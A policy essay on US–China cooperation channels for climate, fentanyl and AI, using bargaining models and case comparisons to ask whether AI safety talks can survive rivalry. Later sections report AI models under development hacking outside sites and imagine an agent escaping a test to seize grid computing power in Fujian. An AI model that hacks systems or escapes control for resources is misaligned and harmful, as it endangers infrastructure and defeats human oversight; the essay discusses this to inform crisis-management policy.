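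Neither government appears to have put the agreement in writing. The Chinese summary of the meeting includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention military AI. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered a much narrower subject, but the White House put it in writing. The only public evidence of the Shenzhen agreement is the word of Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who was listing the successes of the president's trip. He may have described the conversation accurately, but a future government could easily deny that it had promised anything.

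### What is left for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Most of the known agenda is about trade. They still have to complete the planned tariff cuts and decide what happens to the truce after 10 January. Trump's party lost heavily in the midterm elections, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think political changes in Washington, the chip measures and the unfinished tariff deal could all strain relations.

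George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to build trust. This is sensible for a trade negotiation, but it could leave AI until last. Even easier subjects can move slowly, as with the Board of Trade, which the two governments set up to manage the tariff cuts. The White House said the board had begun operating in September, but China's commerce ministry dates its first meeting, held by video, to 13 November.

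In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and that plan could give the AI Dialogue a timetable. Neither government appears to have announced an AI agreement for Miami. If the 90 days for data centres run from the day Washington announced the rule, they end on 14 February 2027, about five weeks after the trade truce expires.

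## Which conditions let cooperation continue

Climate, fentanyl and AI each provide two cases to compare, because work on each subject stopped or changed form partway through.

| Channel | Main shocks | Did it keep meeting? | What it delivered | Price asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 2021–22 | Sanctions in 2021; Pelosi's Taiwan visit in August 2022 | Yes in 2021; suspended after the visit | Two joint texts, with little follow-up | A softer China policy and relief for solar firms; Washington refused |
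| Climate, 2023–25 | US tariffs on clean technology, May 2024 | Yes, until the change of president | Sunnylands statement; two working group meetings | None known |
| Counternarcotics group, 2023–24 | The same tariffs | Yes | Arrests, company closures, three newly scheduled precursors | Removal of a police institute from the Entity List; Washington paid |
| Fentanyl, 2025–26 | Fentanyl tariffs; forced-labour duty in July 2026 | Police contacts did; the 2024 group seems to have lapsed | Export permits for 18 chemicals; joint arrests | A lower fentanyl tariff; Washington paid |
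| AI talks, 2024 | US tariffs, announced on the day of the meeting | No second round | No joint text, though a nuclear statement followed in Lima | Relief from chip controls; Washington refused |
| AI Dialogue, 2026 | Chip rule of 16 November | The presidents met; no separate session announced | Plans for regular talks and an incident channel | None made public, though Beijing wants chip controls eased |

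Washington raised tariffs every year from 2024 to 2026, but this did not clearly stop any of these channels. One trip to Taiwan, however, stopped the climate talks within days. The kind of shock therefore seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the channel, so it is harder to credit any channel's survival to its design.

### Leaders and envoys

The most obvious condition is backing from both presidents. Biden and Xi endorsed the climate and drug groups at Woodside, and both groups met again after the May 2024 tariffs. In November 2026, Trump and Xi met as planned three days after the new chip rule. Xi met Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

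But the AI talks of 2024 came out of the same summit as the drug group, and Biden and Xi backed both, yet the talks never reached a second round. Presidents can launch a channel without agreeing on what officials should do in it. They also cannot control their legislatures, as Biden found when Pelosi flew to Taiwan. The House has since passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*), and some senators want Congress to review licences for advanced chips. Either measure could disturb a truce that Trump and Xi both want.

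Leaders' backing matters mainly for talks between senior officials. Trump withdrew his backing from the climate channel in 2025, and the working group had no other American sponsor. Police contacts on drugs, however, continued for a time without a political agreement, as the June 2023 tip shows.

Kerry and Xie are the best evidence that trusted envoys help, since their long acquaintance kept them in touch even after China suspended climate talks in August 2022. But Podesta and Liu Zhenmin had no such history and still kept the climate group going through the 2024 tariffs. Trust probably helps more with drafting a text and restarting talks than with surviving a crisis, since Kerry and Xie trusted each other as much as ever when the talks were suspended.

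### What the channel does

Governments find it easiest to keep promises they would have made anyway. The Glasgow negotiators drew on policies each country had already adopted, and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons required neither military to change its plans. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought China would quite likely have ratified the Kigali Amendment whatever Kerry did. It added that joint announcements of such steps can still create momentum, as they did before the Paris Agreement.

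The fentanyl export permits are evidence against this condition. China would probably not have designed a control list for North America without American pressure, yet it kept adding chemicals to the list after the fentanyl tariff ended. The American climate plan for 2035 is a different kind of counterexample. The Biden administration wanted to cut emissions in any case, but its successor did not, so a promise that suits one government may not suit the next. Relying on such promises also has a drawback, since a channel that only records existing plans achieves little.

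Technical work below the political level has a good record on drugs. In February 2025, the month of the first fentanyl tariff, Chinese police used American intelligence to seize a large amount of methamphetamine. Recent unofficial talks between experts from the two countries have covered precursors that neither government has scheduled, according to a Shanghai University drug policy scholar quoted by Yuyuan Tantian. American chemists are studying which ones traffickers might use next.

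The methane experts in the climate working group did equally technical work, but their sub-group did not survive the change of president, perhaps because they were serving a policy that Trump abandoned, whereas police officers have their own cases to solve. Politics can still disrupt drug enforcement. Vanda Felbab-Brown argued in Brookings' *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* (2024) that for about a year and a half after August 2022, Beijing deliberately did too little against traffickers at home.

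Talks between unofficial experts have lasted longest. The AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has held 12 rounds since 2019, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president, according to Yaqi Li's essay in China Focus. Private foundations pay for it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. Its main product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Li acknowledges that such work seldom reaches policymakers, which may be partly why governments leave it alone.

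Limiting talks to a narrow subject keeps other disputes off the agenda. The Lima statement avoided the dispute over chips this way, after it had dominated the broad forum in Geneva. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the New York talks of September 2026 also left out chip controls when Washington proposed the incident channel.

A narrow agenda gives talks less protection against outside shocks. Drug enforcement is a much narrower subject than climate change, but Beijing suspended cooperation on both on the same day in 2022. The 2024 climate group covered five subjects and met twice. A subject can also expand, as Haas argued of issues in general. Bessent's agenda for the AI Dialogue expanded between May and November 2026.

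### Matching interests

If both countries suffer from a problem, neither should want to stop working on it. The 2021 climate talks seem to support this, because both governments wanted a result in Glasgow and kept negotiating even though relations were bad that year. The Carnegie Endowment argues similarly that people could misuse an AI model from either country to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

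In two of the cases, shared harm does not explain whether cooperation continued. Climate change harms both countries, but Beijing suspended climate talks in 2022. Fentanyl kills far more people in the United States than in China, yet drug cooperation survived the tariff war of 2025. A simple model can explain both exceptions by separating the harm a problem causes from the value of working on it together.

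### A model of suspension

A government suspends a channel when it values the pressure or signal it gains more than the cooperation it loses. Suspension creates pressure if the other side might give something up to restore the channel. It can also signal resolve to rivals or to the public at home, even if the other side concedes nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year of drug cooperation is worth 10 points to Washington and 2 to Beijing, and that during a serious dispute each point one side loses gives the other half a point of useful pressure. If Beijing halts the channel, it gains 5 points and loses 2, so it halts. Washington would gain 1 and lose 10, so it can hardly threaten to halt the channel itself.

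Now suppose joint work on a problem is worth 8 to each side. By suspending it, Beijing would gain 4 in pressure but lose 8, so it continues. It would suspend the work only if doing so also sent a signal worth more than 4. A signal in response to a new tariff might not be worth that much, but one in response to a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the House might be.

| | Fentanyl | Problem that hurts both equally | Fentanyl and fugitives together |
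|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's loss from a halt | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Beijing's loss from a halt | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Pressure that Beijing gains | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Does Beijing halt for pressure alone? | Yes | No | No |
| Signal needed to make it halt | None | More than 4 | More than 4 |

The last column adds the return of fugitives, which Beijing has long wanted. If that is worth 8 to Beijing and 2 to Washington, and a halt would end both kinds of help, the combined channel is as sturdy as one on a shared problem. Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* calls this mutual linkage. The handovers of 2026 suggest that the two police forces have begun to make such exchanges. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) models a stricter arrangement called tie-in, in which any agreement must cover several subjects at once. Wang Yi's demands of Kerry came close to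 this, but settling everything together is far harder than adding one related subject that the other side cares about.

The model also shows why a shared problem did not protect the climate talks. Warming may harm both countries badly, but China can cut its emissions without talking to Washington. If the talks were worth only 2 points to Beijing and 6 to the Biden administration, Beijing gained 3 points of pressure and lost 2 points of value by halting them. Shared harm makes talks durable only if each country needs the other's help to reduce that harm.

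Rivalry may even produce some of the benefits that talks are meant to produce. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that competition between the two countries can bring more aid to developing countries, much of it for climate projects. *Sino-American competition and the future of climate cooperation* (2023) calls for a more rigorous assessment of whether competition might help rather than harm. To the extent that competition helps, a government loses less by leaving the talks.

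Trump's tariff gave Beijing more to lose from halting drug cooperation in 2025, because a halt would have put tariff relief at risk. Without that risk, the model would have predicted a halt, since the two governments were in a bitter dispute and Washington needed the help much more. If the hope of tariff relief was worth 6 to Beijing, it would have lost 8 and gained 5 by halting cooperation. Beijing complained that the tariffs "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*, but still placed more chemicals under legal control in June.

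Real governments do not know how much the other side values cooperation, and often disagree internally about how much they value it themselves. A halt may also hurt the side that imposes it more later than at first, because the other side learns to manage without the channel. The Zawya article *The limits to US-China climate cooperation* argued in 2021 that obstructing climate work would badly hurt either president in international opinion. Beijing accepted that risk a year later, so it must have expected little damage or valued the signal highly.

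### Why eagerness raises the price

In the same example, drug cooperation is worth 12 points to the two countries together, but Beijing gets only 2 of them. If they reopen a closed drug channel and divide the benefit equally, each gets 6, so Washington must give Beijing something worth 4. On the shared problem, each side already gets 8, so neither owes the other anything.

Suppose that American officials then plead for help so openly that Beijing raises its estimate of the channel's value to Washington from 10 to 14. An equal division now requires Washington to concede 6 points. If the true value is still 10, Washington keeps only 4. The pressure Beijing expects a future halt to put on Washington also rises, from 5 to 7. Showing eagerness therefore increases both what Washington must concede to open a channel and Beijing's temptation to close it later.

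Beijing knows that the United States needs cooperation on drugs more than China does. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that many of the publicly known joint cases began with American requests, and quoted Zhang Li, a scholar at China's police university, as saying the United States has a very strong need for this help. In 2023 American senators pressed Chinese officials about fentanyl and learned that talks would require lifting a sanction.

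Washington can lose bargaining power in the same way when Beijing becomes less interested in what it can offer. Chip controls were absent from the May 2026 summit partly because they had become less urgent for Beijing as it built up its own chip industry, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). If that is right, an offer to ease the controls will win less from Beijing than it would have in 2024.

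An elected government cannot easily pretend not to care when tens of thousands of its citizens are dying each year. Washington had more success making it damaging for Beijing to stay out. According to Felbab-Brown, the United States launched a global coalition against synthetic drugs in July 2023, which nearly 100 countries joined without China. In September it put China on its annual list of major drug-producing or transit countries, which hurt a government that prides itself on being tough on drugs. In the model, raising Beijing's stake from 2 to 6 halves the concession needed to reopen the channel, and pressure alone no longer justifies a halt.

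Cooperation still requires some eagerness from the governments involved. The climate channel ended in 2025 because the American government no longer wanted it, and it would have ended even if keeping it open had required fewer concessions.

### Do channels simply follow relations?

Many specialists would say that cooperation rises and falls with overall relations, and that the design of a channel makes little difference. Lauri Myllyvirta, an energy analyst, said in the South China Morning Post's *Climate crisis unlikely to turn rivals China and the US into green collaborators* that China's refusal to separate climate from the rest of the relationship was "completely predictable". Tang and Wang (2023), writing from the Chinese side in *Casting aside separation*, argued that climate cooperation would lose momentum if relations kept worsening.

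The theory has some support from outside US–China relations. Brookings' *China and synthetic drugs* reports that police cooperation between China and Australia also withered as their relations grew tense. Felbab-Brown said in Brookings' *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis* that China offers such help to countries with which it has or wants good relations and denies it to others. The 2022 suspension therefore followed China's "standard script".

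The overall state of US–China relations explains the large turning points better than the other conditions do. In August 2022 Beijing stopped eight kinds of contact at once, which their separate subjects cannot explain. The restart at Woodside also covered several subjects, and Felbab-Brown told the Senate that Beijing's main motive for resuming drug cooperation was to stabilise the relationship. The AI Dialogue of 2026 also fits this pattern. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* places the May summit in a six-month period of mutual de-escalation, during which Washington had eased some chip controls and Beijing had suspended controls on rare earths. Fudan University (2026) likewise credits a new vision of "strategic stability" between the two countries with helping to bring AI into their official talks.

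The theory explains the period between those turning points less well. By the end of 2021, Felbab-Brown writes, Beijing was no longer interested in meaningful cooperation on drugs, yet Kerry and Xie had just finished their second joint climate text of that year. If general relations alone determined cooperation, the two channels should have moved in the same direction.

The AI talks lapsed in 2024 while US–China relations were fairly steady, and climate stayed off the agenda in 2026 even though relations were warm. Domestic politics explains the absence of climate talks better than the state of relations does. An MIT working paper on climate and trade rivalry uses the idea of a two-level game, in which leaders bargain abroad and at home at the same time. Trump had no supporters to satisfy by reopening the climate talks, so better relations with Xi did not revive them.

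Felbab-Brown also warned in April 2024 that a new crisis could disrupt drug cooperation. The tariff war came within a year, and the police kept working together. It may be a poor test of the warning, since it did not involve Taiwan and gave Beijing a reason to cooperate, but it shows that bad relations do not always stop a channel.

Cooperation can also affect the wider relationship. The Zawya article suggested that the two governments were using climate work to keep their relationship from turning into outright enmity. If governments open channels to improve relations, cooperation and relations will improve together, whichever one causes the change. Most likely, general relations determine when many channels open or close at once, while each side's interest in a subject determines which channels last between those shifts.

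### Who gains from separation

American critics have warned that separate channels let Beijing collect concessions, and the fentanyl cases offer some evidence, since Washington lifted a sanction in 2023 and halved a tariff in 2025. Zoe Liu adds that Beijing may respond to pressure with visible regulatory steps but fail to sustain local enforcement, in which case Washington would have gained very little from its concessions.

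However, these concessions came from linking one issue to another. Beijing tied drug talks to the police institute, and Trump tied tariffs to drugs. Washington tried hardest to keep the climate channel separate, and Kerry conceded nothing there. But Beijing suspended that channel when a crisis came, perhaps partly because it was gaining so little from the talks. Refusing to make concessions protects a government from extortion but may give its partner less reason to keep cooperating.

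Beijing objects that separating cooperation from rivalry lets Washington put pressure on China without consequences. The United States can restrict chip exports and arm Taiwan, then still ask for help with drugs. Felbab-Brown's account of the 2019 controls on fentanyl partly supports this complaint. Beijing expected lower tariffs from Trump in return, and later expected less strategic competition from Biden, but got neither. Shi wrote that China saw American climate diplomacy as part of a grand bargain between the two powers, so a request to treat climate separately would look like an attempt to get China's cooperation while giving less in return.

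China has other ways to put pressure on Washington, though. In 2025 it put tariffs on American farm goods and threatened supplies of rare earths, both of which hurt more than cancelling a meeting on precursors. Zha Daojiong of Peking University argues that drug cooperation should stay consistent whatever happens in trade. In *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations*, Zha adds that either country could gain soft power by finding effective answers to the opioid problem, which gives Beijing its own reason to succeed.

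The Chinese objection is stronger for fentanyl than for a shared problem, because a country that benefits much less than its partner from cooperation can reasonably ask for something in return. Asking for help within the same subject, such as the return of fugitives or equipment for a drug laboratory, would do less damage than demanding a change of policy on Taiwan.

Beijing's recent behaviour on AI has been milder than its stated principle. In its protest against the federal ban on Chinese AI in October 2026, the commerce ministry also asked the United States to "make good use" of the AI Dialogue, according to Xinhua. The ministry treated the dialogue as a place to pursue its complaint and did not threaten to end the talks.

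### How much six cases can prove

Six cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most. A condition that had no effect and was present or absent at random in each case would still match all six outcomes one time in 64. With six such conditions, the chance that at least one would match all six outcomes is about 9%.

The problem is worse than this because the cases are connected. The August 2022 crisis stopped work on both climate and drugs. The Woodside summit started or supported channels on climate, drugs and AI, and the change of president in January 2025 ended or altered all three. If the six cases contain only as much information as three independent ones, the chance that an irrelevant condition would fit every case rises to about 55%.

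Several conditions also changed at the same time. The 2024 channels had leaders' backing, fairly calm relations and officials who expected an American election in November, so nobody can say how they would have done with only one of these. Some outcomes are also uncertain. A private session of the AI Dialogue in November would change one entry in the table, as would proof that the 2024 drug group still exists under another name.

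A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. The climate talks under Podesta and Liu Zhenmin show that a channel can survive a shock without old friends in charge, and the Geneva AI talks show that a presidential agreement does not guarantee a second meeting. Wang Yi's warning about the climate oasis is harder to test because he said only "sooner or later" and gave no date.

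## Whether AI can be kept separate, and by what means

Methane and drug precursors have little military use, so a government can cooperate on them without weakening its armed forces. AI is harder to separate because the same models and processors are used in business, weapons and hacking. Most objections to a separate AI channel start from this overlap.

### One technology, many uses

An AI model that finds software flaws for repair can also find them for attack, so sharing it with a rival to improve safety would also give that rival a means of attack. Claude Mythos is a good example. In April 2026 its American developer, Anthropic, announced that the model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic set up a programme to help organisations protect themselves, which grew to 150 members in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander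 point out that none of the members was Chinese. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

Restraint is also difficult because a government that makes its companies delay a powerful model gives up some commercial and military advantage, and its rival may use the time to catch up. Bessent rejected a pause for this reason on 8 September 2026, saying that the Chinese would not pause, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* (Sheng, 2025) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would gain by cooperating but neither can count on the other. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026) that racing does not solve the problem, because the harder each side seeks security through a technological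 lead, the more insecure both may become.

The objection is strong against limits on what either country may build, but weak against an exchange of warnings, which slows neither country down. Clean technology was an economic contest too, and the climate working group still met after the American tariffs of 2024. But nobody asked the climate officials to limit the production of solar panels, and solar panels, unlike AI, can't be used for cyberattacks. The climate record shows that commercial rivalry need not stop talks, but it is a poor guide to whether military rivalry would.

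### The nuclear precedent

American and Soviet collaboration on nuclear safety during the Cold War is a closer comparison. Castro (2025), in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, likens it to joint AI safety research, incident reporting and red-team testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes how the main agreements came about. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed the American and Soviet governments that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. The Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph runner, and its ambassador later recalled praying that the runner would not stop to chat. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963. A 1971 agreement covered contact about nuclear accidents and warnings of planned missile launches, and another in 1972 dealt with incidents at sea. Zhou Bo, a senior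 colonel in the Chinese military, has praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing US–China competition.

None of these three agreements required either side to give up a weapon. This feature is the most likely to carry over to AI, because rivals can warn each other about a dangerous technology without agreeing to limit it.

Other parts may not carry over. Washington and Moscow were roughly equal in military power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Beijing are not, and that this makes Beijing warier of arrangements for managing crises (Freeman and McFarland, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, 2026). Kimmel similarly argues that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind. It may treat AI the same way.

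If Beijing is reluctant because its AI is weaker, it should become less reluctant as its AI improves. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites an October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. Washington may then become the reluctant side, because with a smaller lead it could concede less without falling behind.

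### Chips, companies and promises

Chip controls dominated the 2024 Geneva talks, and Americans usually propose discussing them elsewhere. Kimmel would leave them in the economic channels that already handle them. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants much tighter controls. McGuire also wants to keep export controls out of the AI talks, and thinks even stricter controls would not prevent cooperation on safety.

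Americans can easily agree to keep AI safety separate from rivalry because doing so leaves their chip controls in place. A post from China's state broadcaster before the September talks proposed a different separation, between real security threats and mere technological competition. Both governments say they want to keep safety apart from rivalry, but they disagree about whether chips are a matter of safety or of rivalry.

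The dispute over American chips may become less important. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Beijing no longer wants to depend on chips that Washington could cut off, and would accept weaker ones from Huawei for a time. But Beijing's angry response four days later to the American rule on renting chips abroad suggests that it is still interested in American chips.

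Another difficulty is that companies know the most about the technology. The superpowers owned their warheads, but if an AI model escaped, the company that built it would probably be the first to know. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because the people who understand advanced models cannot make policy or manage a national crisis. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds the same weakness in both governments.

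The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test the main American developers' models before release, and the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees security assessments of Chinese models. Singer wants Washington to prepare its positions with the developers while keeping in mind that they have their own interests. But the developers may not have much to share. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in Thorbecke (2026), *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*.

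Promises about AI are also hard to check. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. The agreement soon failed, and Kimmel explains that neither side trusted the other to judge intent. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by asking for explanations before commitments. Sheehan argues that officials in regular technical talks can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, even if they cannot confirm what those counterparts will do about it. This evidence is limited, since a well-prepared official could describe tests that no company has run. It may be enough for an exchange of methods, but it would not be enough for a mutual limit on powerful models.

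### What a safety exchange gives away

Teaching a rival to make its AI safer can also make that AI more capable. Testing whether a model can design a dangerous virus, for example, requires some knowledge of how to design one. Sheehan suggests weighing the two effects. A technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

The bargain looks less one-sided when the governments repeat it. If they share ten such techniques that work independently, and "25% safer" means a quarter less risk, the models that receive all ten become about 22% more capable and about 94% less risky. A safety researcher would gladly accept that exchange, but a defence ministry might hesitate, particularly since nobody can measure either percentage with much confidence.

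The risk of leaks varies by subject, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Two governments can compare how they organise a red team without revealing what it found. Singer would forbid explaining how to make models disclose sensitive data, and would withhold specialist biological knowledge. Chinese experts want limits too. Cai would accept exchanges on testing methods, but not "intrusive audits" of training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* also rules out sharing weights or source code. Since neither side is asking for the most valuable material, the risk of leaks is more a reason to choose subjects carefully than to refuse talks.

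The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest research on keeping AI under human control. It argues that the United States might gain by publishing some of this work even if China published nothing, because Chinese models would become less likely to escape human control. That reasoning holds only if the research does little to make AI more capable.

### Harm that arrives quickly

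AI should in one respect be easier to keep separate from rivalry than climate, because a runaway AI system or a criminal with a powerful model could do serious damage in either country within hours. The harm from a missed meeting on methane is spread over decades, and nobody can measure it.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were still developing had hacked other organisations' sites. One victim was Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Xiao notes that a Chinese model from the developer Z.ai, which anyone may download, helped to contain the OpenAI system. No official channel was necessary, but the use of a Chinese model to help contain an American one is some evidence that each country has a practical use for the other's help.

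In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh acknowledge that China may ask for concessions before joining an alert line, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear roughly the same dangers, because neither would then gain by making the line conditional on concessions. They see signs of this shared concern in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

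Beijing's record with hotlines is the main reason for doubt. After American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's calls for several days. After a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador. American defence chiefs could not reach their counterparts during Pelosi's visit in 2022, or after the balloon incident in 2023. Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage the United States to operate more boldly near China.

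The exception came in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese commanders feared an American attack before the presidential election. Beijing had refused to talk when it wanted to show anger, but this time it badly wanted information, so the commanders took a call from General Mark Milley, who assured them that no attack was coming.

### A runaway agent during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose another senior American politician visits Taiwan. China begins military exercises and suspends several channels. On the third night, an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and breaks into the electricity grid's control systems in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, in search of computing power. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to American computers. The grid supplies bases taking part in the exercises, so the intrusion looks to Chinese commanders like preparation for war.

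The company discovers the escape and tells Washington two hours later. The defence hotline is little help, since it requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. If an alert line is working, an American duty officer can send a written message within minutes explaining what has escaped, how to recognise it and how to block it. Chinese engineers can test the instructions by following them and seeing whether the intrusion stops. That would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, but an attacker would have little reason to explain how to block it.

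The suspension model from the climate and drug cases allows a rough comparison. In the climate example, Beijing lost 2 points by halting the talks and gained 3 in pressure. If the chance of a serious AI accident during the crisis is 2%, and having no alert line would make the accident 500 points worse for each side, the expected loss from suspending the line is 10 points each. Beijing would gain half of Washington's loss, or 5 points, as pressure.

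| | Halting climate talks | Halting the alert line |
|---|---|---|
| When the harm arrives | Over decades | Within hours, if there is an accident |
| Beijing's expected loss | 2 | 10 |
| Pressure that Beijing gains | 3 | 5 |
| Signal needed to justify a halt | None | More than 5 |

The result depends on how likely Beijing thinks an accident is. If it puts the chance at 0.2%, its expected loss falls to 1 point and the pressure to half a point, so even a weak signal of anger would justify cutting the line. The full loss occurs only when an accident happens, and by then it may be too late to bring the staff back. Settling the line's status in a calm period is therefore safer than relying on Beijing's judgement during a crisis.

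A Chinese accident would be harder to handle because Beijing would have to admit a failure to its rival during a crisis. Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese officials avoid talking to Washington until top leaders have decided how to respond, which can take days. The line would probably be more reliable for sending warnings to Beijing than for receiving them.

### Which subjects separate most easily

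"AI" covers too much for a single answer. The table puts seven subjects in rough order, from the easiest to separate to the hardest.

| Subject | What both sides want | What ties it to the rivalry | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist and criminal misuse | To avoid becoming a target | China's open models | Good |
| Incident alerts | Early warning of accidents | Crises over Taiwan; fear of showing weakness | Good for civilian accidents |
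| Nuclear command | Human control of launches | Secrecy about warning systems | Good for the principle, poor for details |
| Testing methods | Better tests | Leaks of capability | Fair |
| Military autonomy | No accidental clashes | The advantage of speed | Poor |
| Pace of development | Control over powerful models | Any delay may shift the balance | Very poor at present |
| Chips | Very little | The controls exist to preserve an American lead | None |

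Misuse of AI comes first because both governments are potential victims and neither wants to protect the criminals. Xiao considers it the most promising area and suggests starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But nearly all leading Chinese models are open, so anyone, including criminals, can download and alter them. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure to restrict those models as an attempt to hold back China's industry. Officials could keep the subject separate by discussing particular threats and how to make open models safer. Demanding that China stop releasing them would bring back the economic dispute.

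The two presidents agreed in Lima to keep nuclear launches under human control. Sun, of Tsinghua University, proposes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle and later extending it to other strategic weapons. According to aisafetychina, Sun has also said that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Deciding which uses are acceptable would be the hard part, and would require each military to discuss systems it prefers to hide.

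Military autonomy is harder because restraint may lead to deaths or lost battles. Brookings called military uses arguably the most difficult subject and recommended shared expectations about testing systems before armed forces use them. CSIS made a similar proposal for AI that advises leaders in a crisis. Each country would test its own systems for a tendency to recommend escalation, which it has good reason to do anyway.

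More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked Washington to support international efforts to control the pace of the most advanced AI development. The Center for American Progress accepts that a treaty is not achievable and proposes a working group that would begin by narrowly defining the threats that would justify slowing down. Even that is hard to separate from the rivalry, because a joint slowdown would preserve whatever lead the United States had when it began, while a slowdown by one country would help the other. Enforcing either would also probably require monitoring advanced chips, which would bring the most disputed subject back into the talks.

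### What experts expect

In Kimmel's poll for the newsletter ChinaTalk, former American officials and participants in unofficial talks gave each of 12 topics two scores from 1 to 5, one for the chance of real progress and one for its importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. The former officials were hopeful about only two of the topics.

The two groups differed on whether cooperation would work but broadly agreed that it would be valuable. Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

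- the risk that AI models help people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from groups that are not states
- nuclear risk

Of these, only nuclear risk was also among the two topics the former officials thought feasible. The poll therefore identifies topics worth attempting, not ones that experienced negotiators expect to succeed. The sample was also tiny and included no serving Chinese officials, who might have rated the topics differently.

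Kimmel took some of the topics from a 2025 comparison of how the two countries perceive AI risks and propose to govern them. The comparison found strong or moderate overlap on several points, including concern about whether algorithms are transparent and systems are reliable. Both countries also favoured involving many kinds of organisations in AI governance and using AI to improve safety.

This approach draws on what each country has put in writing, so it depends less than the poll on a few people's impressions, but a shared phrase may hide a disagreement. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. It is also easier for two governments to favour reliability than to discuss biological weapons.

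### A channel outside the trade talks

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, makes the clearest case for keeping AI safety out of the economic contest. Thorbecke writes that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips," and wants each side to see what the other fears and what it is doing about those fears, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. Sheehan adds the practical reason that safety work needs continuous effort, and a government that does it half-heartedly as a concession will do it badly. Sheehan would have the Americans walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety for chips.

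Sheng, writing from Hong Kong, recommends a "transactional" dialogue based on fair exchange and each side's interests. The fentanyl record gives this some support, since Washington twice made concessions and got Chinese action in return. But nobody can easily tell whether an AI developer is testing its models carefully, whereas outsiders can count arrests and newly controlled chemicals. Cai's principle of reciprocity offers a middle course, in which each side would give information on incidents or tests and receive the same kind in return. This is still a bargain, but a dispute over soybeans or tariffs would not automatically undo it.

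The Geneva talks showed that moving AI out of the trade talks would not be enough to protect it. The move could also cause AI to lose the attention of Bessent and He Lifeng. Kyle Chan of Brookings said at an event covered by China Daily that a "green light from the top" in China matters even if the talks start small.

A better design might keep senior officials involved but give the technical work its own timetable. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives. The subgroups could keep meeting while senior officials argued over tariffs. They would last longer if they belonged to agencies that needed the information for their own work, as police need information about drug trafficking.

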